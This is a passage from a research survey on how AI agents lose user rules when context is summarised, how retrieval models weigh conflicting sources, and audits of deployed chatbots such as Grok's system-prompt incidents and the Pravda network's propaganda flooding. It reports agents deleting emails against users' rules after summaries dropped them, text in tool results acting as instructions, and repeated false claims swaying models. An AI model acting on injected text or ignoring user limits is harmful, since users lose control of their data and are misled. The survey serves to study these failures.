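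The cheating observed in the study began before the first summary, so the study doesn't show that losing the rules made agents cheat. More frequent summaries also didn't measurably lower the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A deployer that checked only whether the agent finished its work would not have noticed that the rules were gone.

Salle's team also examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions. Summaries kept 81% of the instructions. They lost 6% of those about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. An agent can also use its own files to work out what it was building, but the files don't record what the user told it not to touch.

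Wang and colleagues' summaries did much worse, keeping 17% of rules on average. The team mostly used smaller models and inserted the rules into long histories, many stitched together from separate sessions. So the 81% figure is probably closer to what users of leading coding tools experience. Even so, no method Wang's team tested kept more than 28.6% of the rules that people had written in real software projects.

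### What each way of managing context can do

Selection controls which text the model reads. For example, agent software can clear old tool results, such as web pages the agent has finished with. Salle and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that this improved results on an internal search test by 29%. In their own test with agents replicating research papers, clearing old results made little difference.

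The order of text in the context determines which part comes closest to the model's next answer. Repeating the rule in the first user message after the summary reduced the number of email sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining 13 sessions show that having a rule in the context doesn't guarantee that the model will obey it.

Compression controls how much detail is kept, and its effect depends on the model. The table shows, in percentage points, how three changes to ordinary self-written summaries affected scores for replicating papers. The results come from three papers with two runs each, so small differences mean little.

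| Change | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller model writes the summary | No clear change | −16 | −20 |
| Software removes the agent's reasoning first | No clear change | −16 | No clear change |
| Software also saves the full history to a file | No clear change | No clear change | −14 |

Storage determines what the agent can look up later. Saving the full history did not help any of the three models, even though in principle nothing was lost. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) suggests that this is because an agent that doesn't know what a summary left out has little reason to look for it.

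Storing the rules separately worked much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any lasting rule to a list, which the software then added to the summary. This kept 90% to 95% of the rules, compared with 1% to 12% in ordinary summaries. Compliance on two-option questions, where guessing would score 50%, rose from about 54% to 93% to 96%. The list is also easy to check because a deployer can log it or show it to the user.

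Some software protects important text from compression. According to the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), NorthCUA, an agent that operates a computer, never summarises the task request or the latest few steps. The software Salle's team used puts the system prompt back into the context with each new summary. A deployer using such software should put lasting rules in the system prompt, since rules in the first user message survive only if the summary repeats them.

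Isolating parts of a task in separate contexts controls which text can influence each part. For example, a separate agent can read a long document and return only its findings to the main agent. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) found that single agents' accuracy on a lookup task fell rapidly once inputs exceeded tens of thousands of tokens. It argues that splitting the input should help when the task doesn't require close links between distant parts.

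In a comparison by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, cited by Salle and colleagues, a GPT-5 agent that relied on summaries scored 70.5 on a search test but 0.1 on a task whose answer depended on almost every line of the input. A system that kept the input outside the context and let the model query parts of it separately did better. Separate agents need their own copy of the user's rules, because they see only the text that the main agent or the software passes to them.

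### Why any text can act as an instruction

Models do not fully separate instructions from data. The context reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, any of which can change the probability of the next token. Training makes a model more likely to treat a tool result as information rather than as an instruction, but an ordinary model's design does not guarantee this.

This can cause errors even when nobody intends harm. A medicine leaflet might include advice to ask a doctor before taking another dose. The drug-dose assistant should report that advice but might instead treat it as an order to stop answering questions about doses. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, models kept to the user's expected format or language only 49.8% of the time when text in a tool result called for a different one.

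*ASIDE* (2025) cites experiments by Zverev and colleagues in which no model reliably separated instructions from data, and better prompts and fine-tuning did not solve the problem. The paper proposes changing how the model represents data. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data so that a word in a document has a different representation from the same word in an instruction. With this change, several families of open models separated instructions from data better, even without special safety training.

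Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on tool conflicts shows that leading models have improved a great deal, but no test can rule out failures on text it didn't include. A rule that must always hold therefore has to be enforced outside the model. If the email program requires the user's approval for every deletion, the agent cannot delete anything without that approval, whatever its summary leaves out.

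## Experiments on which sources a model believes

A model that treats retrieved text as information and not as an instruction may still retrieve documents that disagree. In this section, a model "believes" a source if it gives that source's answer. Models tend to favour official sources over individuals, but repeating the individual's claim can reverse the preference. Restricting retrieval to approved sources improved accuracy in one medical test, though a narrow list also excludes useful text. Citations make answers easier to check, but many don't fully support the claims they accompany.

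### Five steps from search to citation

The user from the earlier example asks at noon about a second dose of Tylenol, four hours after the first. The official leaflet says to wait six hours, but two forum posts claim that four is enough. Five steps affect which answer the user gets:

1. **Collection.** The deployer decides what the search can reach. If the collection holds only official leaflets, the forum posts cannot appear.
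2. **Ranking.** The search software selects a few passages. A post worded much like the question may rank above the leaflet.
3. **Labelling.** The software can give the model each passage's publisher and date, or only the bare text.
4. **Weighing.** The model produces an answer from the passages and from what it learned in training.
5. **Citation.** The model links its claims to passages so that the user can check them.

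A deployer that runs its own search controls the first three steps directly. It can influence the last two only through training and instructions.

Commercial products differ in the first two steps. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of four chatbots. A search returned about 5 results on average in DeepSeek and 14 in ChatGPT. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results in ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's. A forum post about paracetamol is therefore more likely to reach some models than others.

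### A test with invented facts and sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated how models weigh conflicting sources. They gave 13 open-weight models 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, products and events. The two tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth. No model could have learned the answer in training, because the facts were invented. The sources were invented too, so a model's associations with a real newspaper could not affect the result. They included government agencies and newspapers in fictional places, people with common names, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505.

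The model had to choose between answers A and B. The researchers measured how much its choice changed when they named the sources:

preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources)

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.50 when neither table has a source. The researchers then attribute A to a government agency and B to a social media user, and the probability rises to 0.70. The preference for the agency is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. If the probability had instead risen from 0.60 to 0.70, the preference would be only 0.10. The subtraction removes any leaning towards A that is unrelated to the source. The researchers also presented every pair in both orders to offset position bias.

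All 13 models preferred a fact with a named source to one marked as having none. Across models, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, followed by individuals and social media users. Eleven models preferred both types of institution to individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title had little effect.

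This suggests that labelling would help the leaflet against one forum post. The second post could reverse the result. Schuster and colleagues tested three ways of strengthening a social media claim against a government one:

| Form of the social media claim | Average change in preference, in points | Source that models then preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 | Social media |
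| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 | Social media |
| One table naming two users | 6.2 | Government |

The models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people who posted it. One user who posted the same claim twice had nearly as much effect as two users. Anyone who can publish many copies of a false claim, as propaganda sites do, could exploit this.

A deployer could merge identical passages and list all their sources together, as in the last row. Schuster and colleagues caution that duplicates are harder to find in real collections, and that software should not merge them without considering their sources. Two hospitals that independently report the same side effect provide more evidence than one.

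Most of the models also rarely declined to answer. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 gave it an average probability below 10% for pairs without sources, even though nothing in the tables could settle the question. Qwen2.5-32B gave it the highest probability, 59.4%. Naming the sources made little difference for most models.

An instruction to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order. The team therefore fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a model with 4 billion weights. An unchanged copy, the teacher, saw each conflict without repetition. The copy in training, the student, saw it both with and without a repeated table. Training minimised

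0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

where D measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's. The teacher never sees a repeated table, so the student learns to answer as if each table appeared once.

This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut repetition bias by up to 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, and kept at least 72.5% of the original source preferences. It also worked for government and social media sources, although the training examples included only newspapers and individuals. The researchers tested it on only one small model, with tidy tables and one-letter answers.

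The study also measures only which sources a model prefers. Both facts in each pair were invented and equally plausible, so the results can't show whether favouring government sources makes a model right more often.

### Real names can outweigh content

The name of a real source can help a model judge relevance. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on articles with equivalent content but different source names. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers but 19% of the time for computer vision papers.

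Other preferences were less sensible. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it was labelled with its full name, but 53% of the time when it was labelled with its X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit this reliance on familiar names. They also tried prompting models to disregard sources, which was largely ineffective.

Models can also choose a worse result when it comes from a source they prefer. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers. They compared pairs of results in which one met every requirement the other did, plus one more, and counted only cases where the model selected exactly one of the two. When the worse result came from a preferred source and the better one from a disliked source, models typically chose the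 worse one 68% of the time. They did so 2% of the time when the sources were reversed, and 19% of the time when both sources were neutral.

Most models favoured Booking.com, for example, and half avoided Expedia. Models were more likely to select the same item when it carried a preferred source's name. When the team built preference-tuning data in which one source usually had the better item, the model trained on it learned to favour that source.

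Labels are therefore more useful for some questions than others. The publisher of a dosing leaflet is a good reason to trust it, but the name of a booking site is little help in judging whether a hotel has parking. Song and colleagues reduced the preference by supplying missing details about the items or adding a prompt that countered assumptions about the source.

### When a document contradicts what the model learned

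A model may learn the six-hour interval in training and later retrieve only a forum post that gives four hours. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested this kind of knowledge conflict with 3,629 questions about news events. For each question, a model wrote one passage supporting a false answer and another supporting the true one.

An ordinary prompt told models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to give the answer they believed correct. A second prompt, Verify, told them to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from it or decline. The table shows how often models gave the false answer, in per cent. "Older" events happened before the models' training data ended, and "newer" ones afterwards.

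| Model | Older, ordinary | Older, Verify | Newer, ordinary | Newer, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 93.4 | 89.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 86.8 | 88.8 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.0 | 91.2 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 80.5 | 94.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not tested | Not tested | 71.6 | 60.9 |

The Verify prompt was meant to make models more careful, but it made all five models tested on older events more likely to repeat a falsehood. This is probably because it also told them to prioritise the passage they were given over their own knowledge. On 902 newer questions, a prompt that prioritised the passage without asking for a check produced more false answers than Verify. For o4-mini, the rate of false answers was 82.3% with the ordinary prompt, 97.3% with the prompt that only prioritised the passage, and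 95.6% with Verify. The prompts also differed in other wording, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of the two instructions.

Verify also made models decline to answer when the passage was true. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages about older events fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it declined to answer questions it had previously answered correctly.

A third prompt warned the model that the passage might be misleading and told it to prioritize its own knowledge. On older events, this prompt restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that Verify had displaced, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point. It helped less when the model had little relevant knowledge. On the 902 newer questions, o4-mini still gave the false answer 75.2% of the time.

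No single priority rule suits the drug-dose assistant. It should follow a leaflet that has changed since its training, but it should not follow a forum post just because a search returned it. An instruction to give official leaflets priority would distinguish the two. Lai and Huang didn't test such an instruction, since their passages had no source labels. The newest model they tested, GPT-5.1, is also more than a year old.

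Other studies confirm that trained knowledge protects models unevenly against false documents. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single passage at least 94% of the time, however certain their trained knowledge was. But *Task Matters* (2025) found that models told to rely on the passage still drew on what they had learned, which made their answers worse when the two disagreed. In HealthContradict, Llama often kept a wrong answer even when given a correct document. A deployer therefore has to test whether a model follows false documents and whether it ignores true ones.

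### Restricting retrieval to approved sources

An approved-source list limits what a model can retrieve, so the model never has to weigh sources outside the list, such as forum posts. Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) tested one in neurology in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*. They put 130 questions based on American Academy of Neurology guidelines to three versions of the search assistant Perplexity. Each version answered the questions first by searching the open web, then by searching only the academy's site and its journals' site. Neurologists rated each answer correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which search had produced it.

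| Perplexity version | Correct, open web | Correct, approved sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |

The weakest version gained most from approved sites. These sites barely changed how often the two stronger versions were outright wrong, so those versions gained mainly by turning inaccurate answers into correct ones. Citing at least one non-professional source, such as a blog or news site, halved Sonar's odds of a better mark, but the type of source made no significant difference for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro.

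The test favoured the approved list, because the questions and the two sites came from the same society. Masanneck and colleagues respond that OpenEvidence, a medical assistant with its own index of research, performed similarly, and they take this as a sign that source quality mattered more than the particular site. This is weak support, because OpenEvidence got 82.5% right, much closer to the best open-web result than to the best result with approved sites. A stronger test would pair the same questions with European guidelines, as the team suggests.

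A review of dementia care, *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, found only one study of a retrieval system. That system was easier to use but no more accurate.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems that used a closed collection of legal texts to answer questions about either the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) or a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence did not support. The exact rates are uncertain, because a stricter count of outright contradictions was sometimes higher, which should be impossible under the paper's definitions. The study did not include a comparison with the open web, so it shows that errors remain with official text but not how many errors that text prevents.

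Das and colleagues found that the way a search ranked documents affected how often answers contained unsupported claims, even when every document was official. When GPT-5 answered questions about the GDPR, 20.1% of its answers had an unsupported claim with keyword search and 36.2% with search based on meaning. The order was reversed for the older model Mixtral on the civil code, with 41.1% for keyword search and 13.7% for search based on meaning. These results give a deployer no reason to assume that one search method suits every model and collection.

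Telling a model to use only certain sources restricts it less than giving it a closed collection of documents. One prompt in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) instructed models to use only guidelines from NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, and to give a fixed reply if they found none. The prompt was written for models without retrieval, which could only recall the guidelines from training. Such recall can be poor. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), 14.8% of models' references to statutes and 66.9% of those to precedents were false.

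### Whether citations support the claims

Citations should let a user catch errors from the earlier steps, but a cited page may not support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked research reports written by 14 models. For the leading models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

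More searching made this worse. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the supported share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures may be somewhat too low because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the citation may not have been intended to cover.

Measured citation accuracy depends heavily on the method. *DeepTRACE* (2025) reports accuracy of 40% to 68% for AI search engines and up to 79.1% for their "deep research" modes. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another benchmark on which accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, but finds that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were made up. In the donated conversations and follow-up tests that Amani and colleagues examined, 30% to 46% of all claims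 had support in the citation immediately after them. Many others had support in search results that the model had read but not cited.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections of American heart and diabetes guidelines and required an exact quotation for every claim. The results depended heavily on what counted as support. The table shows results for five of the models, as percentages of all claims.

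| Model | Has an exact quotation | Quotation supports every detail | Every detail supported after a wider search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. Its quotation gave the dose and the purpose but not the week. For the last column, another model searched the sections that the first had read and often found the missing evidence. The guidelines therefore supported most of the claims that Claude Opus 5 cited incompletely, but a reader with only the quotations could not confirm them. Most models did better when explicitly asked to support every detail.

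The drug-dose assistant could make the same mistake if it told the user to wait until 2 p.m. and take no more than six caplets a day, but quoted only the six-hour interval. Even a complete quotation would show only that the answer matches the leaflet. Zhang and colleagues point out that a cited guideline may be out of date.

### Who decides what is authoritative

The right choice of approved sources can depend on the user's country. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) counted the authorities that models named in answers about mental health. They named the FDA, the US medicines regulator, in 19.9% of answers and NICE in 2.9%, but almost never named the British and EU medicines regulators. In *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, DeepSeek with web search followed 80% of US guidelines and 50% of non-US ones. Two other models showed smaller gaps that could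 be due to chance.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation does not make a legal claim reliable unless the source has authority in the relevant jurisdiction and forum on the relevant date. A list of reputable publishers cannot establish this by itself, because a model could still cite a genuine judgment that a higher court has since overturned.

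The case for a narrow list is that it replaces the model's inconsistent judgment of sources with one that people can inspect. If forum posts never enter the context, the model can't favour them over a leaflet because they are repeated. The deployer can publish the list and take responsibility for it, whereas users of a general chatbot may not know which sites its search engine ranks highest. For a question such as the minimum time between doses, where a regulator has approved a specific answer, excluding forums probably loses little.

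The argument against relying on official text is that it can be late, incomplete or wrong. Patients may describe a side effect on a forum before a regulator adds it to the leaflet, and an assistant limited to leaflets could not mention it. If the leaflet misprinted a dose, the assistant would repeat the error and cite the leaflet correctly. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but note that lobbyists can capture institutions and that official views can drown out marginalised people who are better informed. They therefore don't propose a correct order of sources.

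Existing experiments provide little evidence of how often these drawbacks arise. Masanneck and colleagues drew their questions from the academy's own guidance, so a test like theirs could mark an answer as correct when it repeated an official mistake. To measure what a narrow list misses, researchers would need questions on which official guidance was later corrected, along with documents from before the correction.

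A deployer can also keep a wider collection and label official sources so that the model gives them priority. The assistant could then give the leaflet's six-hour interval and mention a credible disagreement, with its source and date. This keeps other views available but relies on the model to weigh the sources, and it tends to favour repeated text. Masanneck and colleagues suggest having a separate program choose the approved sources for each question. That would suit a service covering many countries or specialties, but the program would then decide which sources count as authoritative, so the deployer would need to log its choices so that people could review them.

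## Case reports and audits of deployed systems

In a public product, several inputs can change at once, and outsiders usually see only the answers. The two best-explained failures involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. xAI blamed each failure on a change to Grok's context inputs, and the behaviour stopped within about a day. Audits of chatbots' answers about propaganda and news have found high error rates, but they rarely show whether training data, retrieval or instructions caused the errors.

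### An unauthorised change to Grok's prompt

On 14 May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on other subjects. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that this continued for several hours. Two days later, xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt Grok used on X. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, the company said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

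Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the unauthorised change got around xAI's review process. In February, xAI had blamed another unauthorised change for Grok briefly censoring some sources. This time it promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock.

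The prompt very probably caused Grok's behaviour, which began suddenly, kept to one subject whatever the user asked, and ended within hours, too fast for retraining. But xAI did not disclose how it had changed the model or who was responsible. Grok gave a wording for the prompt that required it to accept the claim of white genocide as real and raise it even in unrelated answers. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that Grok is not a reliable source for this, because models can make such things up.

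Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had not said whether the same prompt change was responsible. The timing makes a link plausible, but an instruction about South Africa doesn't obviously explain why Grok would question the death toll.

### Several explanations for "MechaHitler"

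On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had just changed at least two of Grok's inputs. Over the preceding weekend, it had told Grok in the system prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, it updated code that runs before the bot replies.

People involved or reporting at the time blamed four different things:

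| Explanation | Source | Input it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| The "politically incorrect" instruction | Press reports, as the apparent cause | System prompt |
| Outdated code that exposed Grok to extremist posts | xAI | Assembly of the context |
| Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" | Musk, 9 July | User messages |
| "Too much garbage" in the underlying model | Musk, 12 July | Training data |

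The first explanation comes from Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), which reports that xAI removed the instruction on 8 July. In the second, quoted from its apology in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI says the update was active for 16 hours and was unrelated to the underlying language model. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* adds that an outdated instruction had been included in the prompt by mistake and led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X.

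xAI's account fits the timing, since 16 hours from 11 p.m. ends on the afternoon of 8 July. So does the first explanation, because xAI removed that instruction on the same day. xAI also paused Grok's replies that evening, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, which would have stopped the posts whatever the cause. The evidence that something in the context was responsible is therefore good, but the public record doesn't separate the two changes, and they may have acted together.

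Musk's complaint about training data is harder to assess. According to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour through the system prompt. This is some evidence that a prompt could not correct every tendency in the model, but he gave no test results.

Within a week, text about the earlier version's failure had become retrieved context for a newer model, Grok 4. On 15 July, xAI explained that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the web and picked up the viral "MechaHitler" meme. When asked for its opinion, it reasoned that it had none and looked up what xAI or Musk had said. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the statement, in which xAI also says that it had adjusted the prompts and published the details.

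xAI had promised in May to publish its prompts. This helps outsiders notice a new instruction, but it doesn't tell them what other software adds to the context, such as posts from X.

### Did the Pravda network infect chatbots?

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to reach search engines and AI systems more than human readers. Researchers call this tactic LLM grooming.

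NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested whether ten leading chatbots would repeat false claims spread by a Moscow-based network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots did so 33% of the time. According to The Decoder, the audit used 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. Militarnyi's *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* reports that the chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of answers and gave no response in 18.22%, which leaves about 48% that refuted it. These percentages correspond to 450 answers, or three prompts per story for each chatbot.

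*Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims* (Sadeghi, 2024), an earlier NewsGuard audit of a different Russian network, describes the three prompts: one asked neutrally about a claim, one assumed it was true, and one asked the chatbot to produce disinformation. Of the 570 answers, 152 stated the falsehood outright and 29 repeated it with a caution, which together make up the headline rate of 31.75%.

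The third kind of prompt doesn't test contamination well. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots to write a news article about a whistleblower exposing a Ukrainian "troll factory", and eight did. The user had supplied the false story, so a chatbot could write the article even if the story was in neither its training data nor the sources it retrieved. But some added details from the original article or linked to it, which is better evidence that the network's text had reached them.

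Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) challenge NewsGuard's March 2025 result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They object that NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or scoring scheme, used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and counted claims even when chatbots had flagged them as disinformation. They attribute the result instead to "data voids", topics on which good sources are scarce, so a search returns whatever exists.

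On 22 April 2025, researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern. They repeated each prompt four times per chatbot in each city, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the link to support a falsehood, though about a third of the other 30 presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".

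The citations came only from narrow questions:

| Type of prompt | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Three widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Five claims from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 |
| Five obscure claims found on Pravda sites | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all types of prompt. That doesn't follow if the Pravda network works through search, because flooding the web would then succeed first on obscure topics, where the network's pages may be the only ones available. On well-covered topics, they compete with many reliable pages and may never reach the model. The team considers it unlikely that the network deliberately targets these data voids, because its sites copy pro-Kremlin material regardless of how well other media cover it, but cannot rule it out.

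The two sides agree on more than their headlines suggest. NewsGuard (2025) itself blamed some failures in June 2025 on scarce or late reliable reporting. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes grooming as an attempt to exploit data voids. Freuden, Jankowicz and Marcus (2025) put more weight on the chatbots' poor reasoning about mass-produced falsehoods, and repeated text does sway models in controlled tests. The remaining dispute is mainly about intent and scale, and a chatbot's answers can't show why someone published the pages it cites.

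The 33% and 5% figures are also only loosely comparable, because the audits used different chatbots, prompts and scoring. The 5% figure better reflects how chatbots answer plain questions, though it covers only four products on one day. Neither audit shows that Pravda articles changed any model's weights. A citation is evidence that the chatbot retrieved an article, while an answer without one could come from retrieval or training.

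*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers excluded the Pravda network's domains from the training data and filtered Russian-language text more strictly on sensitive topics. They argue that Russian law suppresses dissenting views on these topics, so ordinary Russian web text over-represents the state's position.

### What later propaganda tests found

NewsGuard also regularly tests chatbots on false claims in the news. Its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, which implies that the share of correct debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among questions the chatbots did answer, the share with false claims rose less sharply, from 26% to 35%.

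Even that increase is uncertain. The rate of repeated falsehoods was 20% in NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), so it rose 15 points in a month. Each round uses a small set of claims, and a few difficult ones can change the overall rate. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten claims in January 2026 and found a rate of more than 28%.

A test in mid-July 2026 gave more favourable results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 15 false stories, supplied by NewsGuard, that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. Six chatbots with web access were asked one neutral and one leading question about each story, but were not asked to write disinformation. They debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to start correctly, analyse the claim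 or its sources accurately, and reach the correct conclusion.

NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines, this time counting only complete failures. A search counted as a complete failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, and the AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often. The comparison matters because a user who distrusts a chatbot will probably turn to a search engine.

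Claude's failed answers contained state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones. Retrieving those sources may have contributed to the failures, but the obscurity of a claim could also explain the pattern, because it can make state-aligned pages more common in the results and the question harder to answer.

After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them. This removed those errors, but anyone who later repeats the same queries will measure an improvement that may not extend to new ones.

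### How often news answers have sourcing errors

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a much larger audit of answers to ordinary news questions. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 shared questions in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages for accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, added opinion and context.

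| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

An answer had a sourcing problem if the cited page did not support the claim, the assistant gave no source, or its statement about a source was wrong or impossible to check. Gemini accounted for much of the total, while the other three assistants had sourcing problems in an average of about 18% of answers. All four had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, from 18% to 22% of answers.

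Each question included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few users would add. This may have raised the sourcing error rate, since an assistant could attribute a claim to a broadcaster just to comply. The raters also worked for organisations with a stake in how assistants treat their journalism. Still, many errors took little judgement to spot, such as naming Pope Francis as the current pope weeks after his death.

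The EBU and BBC figures are well over a year old and describe older models. When the EBU called for new rules on AI and news in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the figures.

### A measured improvement with no clear cause

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Between its two rounds, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. The number of answers with no direct link to a source fell from 25 to one.

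This is a documented improvement in products that people use, but the BBC can't attribute it to better sources or prompts. The BBC tested paid versions of several assistants in the first round and free versions in the second. Google also changed Gemini's model between rounds, and the questions and scoring differed slightly.

ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times, and its sourcing improved but its accuracy did not. This is weak evidence of a change in search or instructions, though OpenAI can also update a model without renaming it.

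Masanneck and colleagues' neurology test changed only the sites Perplexity could search, so it is the better example of success with a known cause. xAI also succeeded when it reversed its own changes, but only in fixing a fault it had introduced.

### Why outsiders can rarely assign a cause

In the notation used earlier, the probability of an answer y is p(y | c, θ), where c is the context and θ is the model's weights. For a deployed chatbot, c contains at least the instructions s, the retrieved text r and the user's message u. An outside auditor chooses u and observes y. The company controls s, r and θ, and many combinations of them can produce the same answer.

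Citations help a little in tracing an error to training data or retrieved pages, as three errors from the EBU and BBC audit show. Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006, so it had probably retrieved an old page and treated it as current. In May 2025, Gemini described Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information, so it may have relied on older training data. ChatGPT named the wrong pope and cited an irrelevant Wikipedia page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle. That mistake could have come from training data or from a page that ChatGPT read but did not cite.

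Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) propose assessing web search in chatbots by separately measuring how credible the sources are and how well they support the answer. A low credibility score suggests a problem with retrieval, and a low support score suggests a problem with how the model uses what it finds, but neither measure can detect a hidden instruction.

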